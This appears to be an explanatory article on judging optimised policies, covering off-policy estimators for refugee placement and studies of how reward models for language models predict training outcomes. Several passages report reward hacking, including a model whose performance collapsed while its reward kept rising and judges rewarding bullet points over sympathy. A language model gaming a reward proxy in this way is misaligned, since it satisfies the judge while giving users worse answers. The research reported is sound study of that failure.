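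In sample splitting, the analyst chooses the policy with one part of the data and evaluates it with a model trained on another part. This removes gains that come from luck, because the two parts contain different noise. But using the same penalty in both parts produces nearly the same error, so the second model also predicts the false gain. A misspecified model class can cause the same failure without any penalty. In the treatment example, every large sample gives the same misleading line. The ridge error would disappear with enough records from A, but the usual checks do not show how many are enough.

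### Estimating a policy's value from outcomes

An analyst can avoid relying on the model by using the people who happened to receive what the new policy recommends. This method, inverse-probability weighting, gives more weight to people whose assignment was less likely:

weighted estimate = (1/N) × Σ yᵢ/pᵢ

Here N is the number of people in the held-out data, yᵢ is person i's outcome, and pᵢ is the probability the old process had of giving person i the assignment they received. The sum includes only people whose actual assignment matches the recommendation.

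Suppose the old process sent 1,000 refugees to ten locations at random, with equal probability. About 100 of them would have gone where the new policy would send them. If 45 of those 100 found work, the estimated employment rate under the new policy is (45/0.1)/1,000 = 0.45.

The doubly robust version starts from the model's predictions and corrects them with the observed outcomes:

doubly robust estimate = (1/N) × [Σ mᵢ + Σ (yᵢ − mᵢ)/pᵢ]

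where mᵢ is the model's prediction for person i under the recommended assignment. The first sum covers everyone and the second only the matches. If the model predicts an employment rate of 0.60 for the whole group and also for the 100 matches, the second part is (45 − 60)/0.1/1,000 = −0.15. The estimate is again 0.45, because the correction has removed the model's optimism. With a more accurate model, there is less to correct and the estimate is less noisy.

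Both formulas require that every recommended assignment had some chance of happening under the old process, and that the analyst did not use the held-out data to choose the policy. They also assume that one person's placement does not affect another's outcome, which could be false if many refugees with the same skills moved to one town and competed for the same jobs. The first formula requires the right probabilities. With enough data, the second gives the right answer if either the probabilities or the model is right, so statisticians call it doubly robust. If the probabilities come from a randomised trial, a poor model does not bias the second formula's estimate.

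The main weakness of these methods is noise. With 43 equally likely locations, only about 23 of 1,000 refugees would have been sent to the recommended one, and the estimated employment rate would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Bastani and colleagues think the danger is greatest with a medium amount of data, enough to fit a convincing model but too little to check its predicted benefits. One remedy is to group similar actions so that more records match. Another is to search for policies whose benefit the available data can confirm, instead of those with the highest predicted benefit.

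### The reply from the refugee researchers

Bastani and colleagues sent their criticism to the refugee researchers before publishing it. Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) responded in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*. They used the outcomes of refugees whose actual location matched the algorithm's recommendation to estimate the gains. Their version of the weighted formula divides by the sum of the weights instead of N. The table shows the estimated gains over actual employment rates of about 34 per cent, in percentage points with 95 per cent intervals.

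| Data and models | Model's own estimate | Weighted estimate | Doubly robust estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those of the 2018 study | 13.2 | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) |
| Refugees placed in 2016, new models | 8.4 | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) |

Bansak and colleagues tried ten combinations of data, placement method and assumptions about the old process. Every estimated gain was positive, but the weighted estimates ranged from 1.6 to 20.7 points. The doubly robust estimate was higher than the model's own estimate in seven combinations. A variant that replaces pᵢ with the share of matches observed at each location had intervals above zero in all ten.

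The ten tests reuse much of the same data, so they are not independent. Together they are still good evidence that the recommended placements would have raised employment. They are weaker evidence that the model's figures were accurate, because the doubly robust interval for the original study includes both no gain and a gain much larger than 13.2 points.

Bansak and colleagues suggest that regularisation made their models understate the differences between locations, and so the benefit of good placement. In the ridge example, regularisation produced a predicted difference where none existed. Regularisation can therefore bias the predicted gain in either direction, and held-out accuracy does not show which.

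### Choosing a reward model by its benchmark score

Developers of language models face a similar problem when they choose a reward model. The usual held-out test is ranking accuracy, the share of cases in which the reward model scores a better answer above worse ones. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a test of this kind, with 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. In five areas, the reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing would score 25 per cent.

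They then tested 113 reward models by best-of-n selection, with 16 answers to each prompt. A reward model's benchmark score correlated strongly (0.87) with the average quality of the answers it picked across seven other tests. Best-of-n selection closely resembles the benchmark, and the answers remain typical of the original language model.

Reinforcement learning, by contrast, changes the answers that the reward model has to score. Malik and colleagues trained one language model, Tulu 3, with each of 17 reward models. Before this training, Tulu 3 averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Among well-matched reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5, a higher benchmark score did not lead to a better language model. The trained models had similar averages, near the 60.3 of a comparable model trained by direct preference optimisation.

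Some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores did not improve the language model, Tulu 3, at all. Malik and colleagues think this is because they built these reward models from Llama Instruct, which shares a base model with Tulu 3 but had different later training. Results were also worse when a reward model had learned from different prompts from those used in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues conclude that high accuracy is necessary for good training but not sufficient.

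### Two judges with the same accuracy

Some reward models generate an explanation before choosing the better answer. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two such models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracy on three benchmarks differed by at most 0.6 points. They used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter language model. Training with Qwen3-14B raised the language model's average score on eight tests from 53.9 to 59.1. When they trained it with RRM-32B, its performance collapsed even though the reward kept rising.

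Lai and colleagues looked for the cause in the judges' reasons. In one example, a user is upset about a failed presentation. A judge correctly prefers the sympathetic answer, but only because it has bullet points. A language model trained by such a judge may learn to add bullet points instead of sympathy. To measure how often judges choose the right answer for the wrong reason, Lai and colleagues had another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, compare each judge's reasons with a reference explanation.

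| Benchmark | Accuracy: Qwen3-14B | Accuracy: RRM-32B | Correct choices with wrong reasons: Qwen3-14B | Correct choices with wrong reasons: RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2, in pairs | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

Their fidelity score counts a choice only if both the choice and the reasons are right. Across the judges they tested, this score correlated with the trained language model's performance at 0.92 to 0.96, depending on the benchmark. Ordinary accuracy correlated with it at only 0.22 to 0.38.

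Much of this contrast seems to depend on RRM-32B. Among the six other judges for which the paper lists full results, the correlations are 0.81 to 0.92 for fidelity and 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy. Fidelity is still the better predictor, but six judges are too few to measure the difference precisely. Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the reference explanations, and a judge can have a valid reason that is missing from the reference.

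Training a judge model to be accurate did not make its reasons correct. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B only to choose correctly, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose to 75.5 per cent, but the share of correct choices with wrong reasons also rose, to 46.9 per cent. When they rewarded the judge only if both its choice and its reasons were right, that share fell to 29.2 per cent. The language model trained with this second judge scored 61.7, compared with 59.4 for the one trained with the first.

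### Harmful, harmless and helpful errors

Ranking accuracy counts every wrong ranking as equally bad. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that some errors have little effect on reinforcement learning and that others speed it up. In the simplest version of their theory, each answer receives a push at every moment of training:

push on an answer = its probability × (its reward − the average reward)

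The push raises or lowers the answer's score inside the language model, and a higher score makes the answer more likely. Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.05, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.5, and three bad answers each have a reward of −1 and a probability of 0.15. The average reward is zero, so the push on each answer is its probability times its reward, which is 0.05 for the best answer and 0.4 for the mediocre one. In their experiments with these rewards, the model first learned to give the mediocre answer almost every time and then improved very slowly.

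Different errors in the proxy reward have different effects:

- **Helpful:** the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1. The average reward falls to −0.9, so the push on the best answer rises to 0.095 and the push on the mediocre answer becomes −0.05. The model moves directly towards the best answer.
- **Harmless:** the proxy wrongly gives one of the bad answers −0.5. This is still below the average, so the answer keeps losing probability.
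- **Harmful:** the answer with a probability of 0.5 is really worth −1, but the proxy gives it 0.8. The pushes are 0.05 and 0.4 again, so the model first moves towards a bad answer, although the proxy ranks the best answer first.

The helpful and harmful errors are the same size, 1.8, and affect an answer with the same probability, so they contribute equally to mean squared error. Shang and colleagues prove that the delay caused by a mediocre answer can be arbitrarily long if the best answer starts with a low enough probability. The proof assumes that the answers have unrelated features, and learning a mediocre answer may do less harm if it resembles the best one.

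They found a similar effect when they trained a small language model to follow two instructions at once, one of which it already followed much more often. When each instruction earned half a point, the model could end up learning only the easier one. When it was rewarded only for following both, it learned both in about half the runs and neither in the rest. Withholding partial credit therefore helps only if the model sometimes produces a fully correct answer by chance.

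### How much harm-aware accuracy helps

Shang and colleagues used this theory to adjust ranking accuracy. Their harm-aware accuracy counts a wrong ranking as an error only if the worse answer scores at least as high as the language model's average answer to that prompt. If it scores lower, training would tend to make it less likely anyway.

They trained four language models with each of 13 reward models and used a separate reward model to supply the true reward. The table shows the rank correlation, calculated from their published results, between each measure of accuracy and the gain in true reward.

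| Language model | Ranking accuracy | Harm-aware accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | −0.11 | 0.4 |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | −0.21 | −0.18 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 0.34 | 0.34 |

The adjustment clearly helped with the two Llama models and made almost no difference with the others. All these correlations are uncertain because they are based on only 13 reward models. Both measures predicted less well when the researchers calculated them on RewardBench 2 instead of the training prompts.

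The results for one small reward model, InternLM2-1.8B, show why no single score is enough to predict the effect of optimising against a reward model. Its ranking accuracy was 82.8 per cent in all four cases. It produced the largest gain of the 13 reward models for OLMo, 0.28, but it lowered the true reward of the smaller Llama model by 1.95, while the other 12 raised it by at least 0.35. A version of GPT-4, used as a separate judge, preferred the optimised Llama model to its starting version in only 0.9 per cent of comparisons. Harm-aware accuracy hardly predicted the difference between the two models, at 85.0 per cent for the smaller Llama model and 85.4 per cent for OLMo.

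### Tests that can justify optimisation

The most direct test is a randomised trial of the policy, like ARMMAN's trial of whom to call. Its validity does not depend on the model being right, and it can be fairly small. With independent outcomes, about 370 refugees in each of two groups would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in employment from 34 to 44 per cent. A trial can use every refugee in both groups, whereas inverse-probability weighting discards everyone whose past placement differs from the recommendation. But the result applies only to the policy tested, so a large change to the model may require a new trial.

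If a full trial is too expensive, an analyst can collect a small amount of data on the actions the optimiser would choose. In the ridge example, the model predicts an average outcome of about −0.4 for people with a negative x who go to A, while the true average is −0.8. Sending 100 such people to A would let the analyst estimate the true average to within about 0.1, which is enough to expose the error. Detecting the same error from the extra 0.0025 in mean squared error would take more than a million ordinary held-out records, even if the analyst knew the noise variance exactly. Similarly, people can check a reward model by judging the language model's answers after some optimisation, not just before it.

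Developers can also retrain from scratch. Malik and colleagues recommend applying the highest-scoring reward model's training method to a reward model that shares the language model's lineage, rather than just downloading the highest-scoring one. Developers can then train the language model from its starting point with each candidate and compare the results on tests that played no part in the reward. Lai and colleagues discovered the damage done by RRM-32B this way. Developers need to repeat the runs when chance matters as much as it did in the two-instruction experiment.

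Retraining an evaluation model on new data is less conclusive. If the new model predicts no gain, the gain predicted by the original model may have been due to noise. If it predicts the same gain, the analyst still needs to observe the outcomes of the recommended actions.
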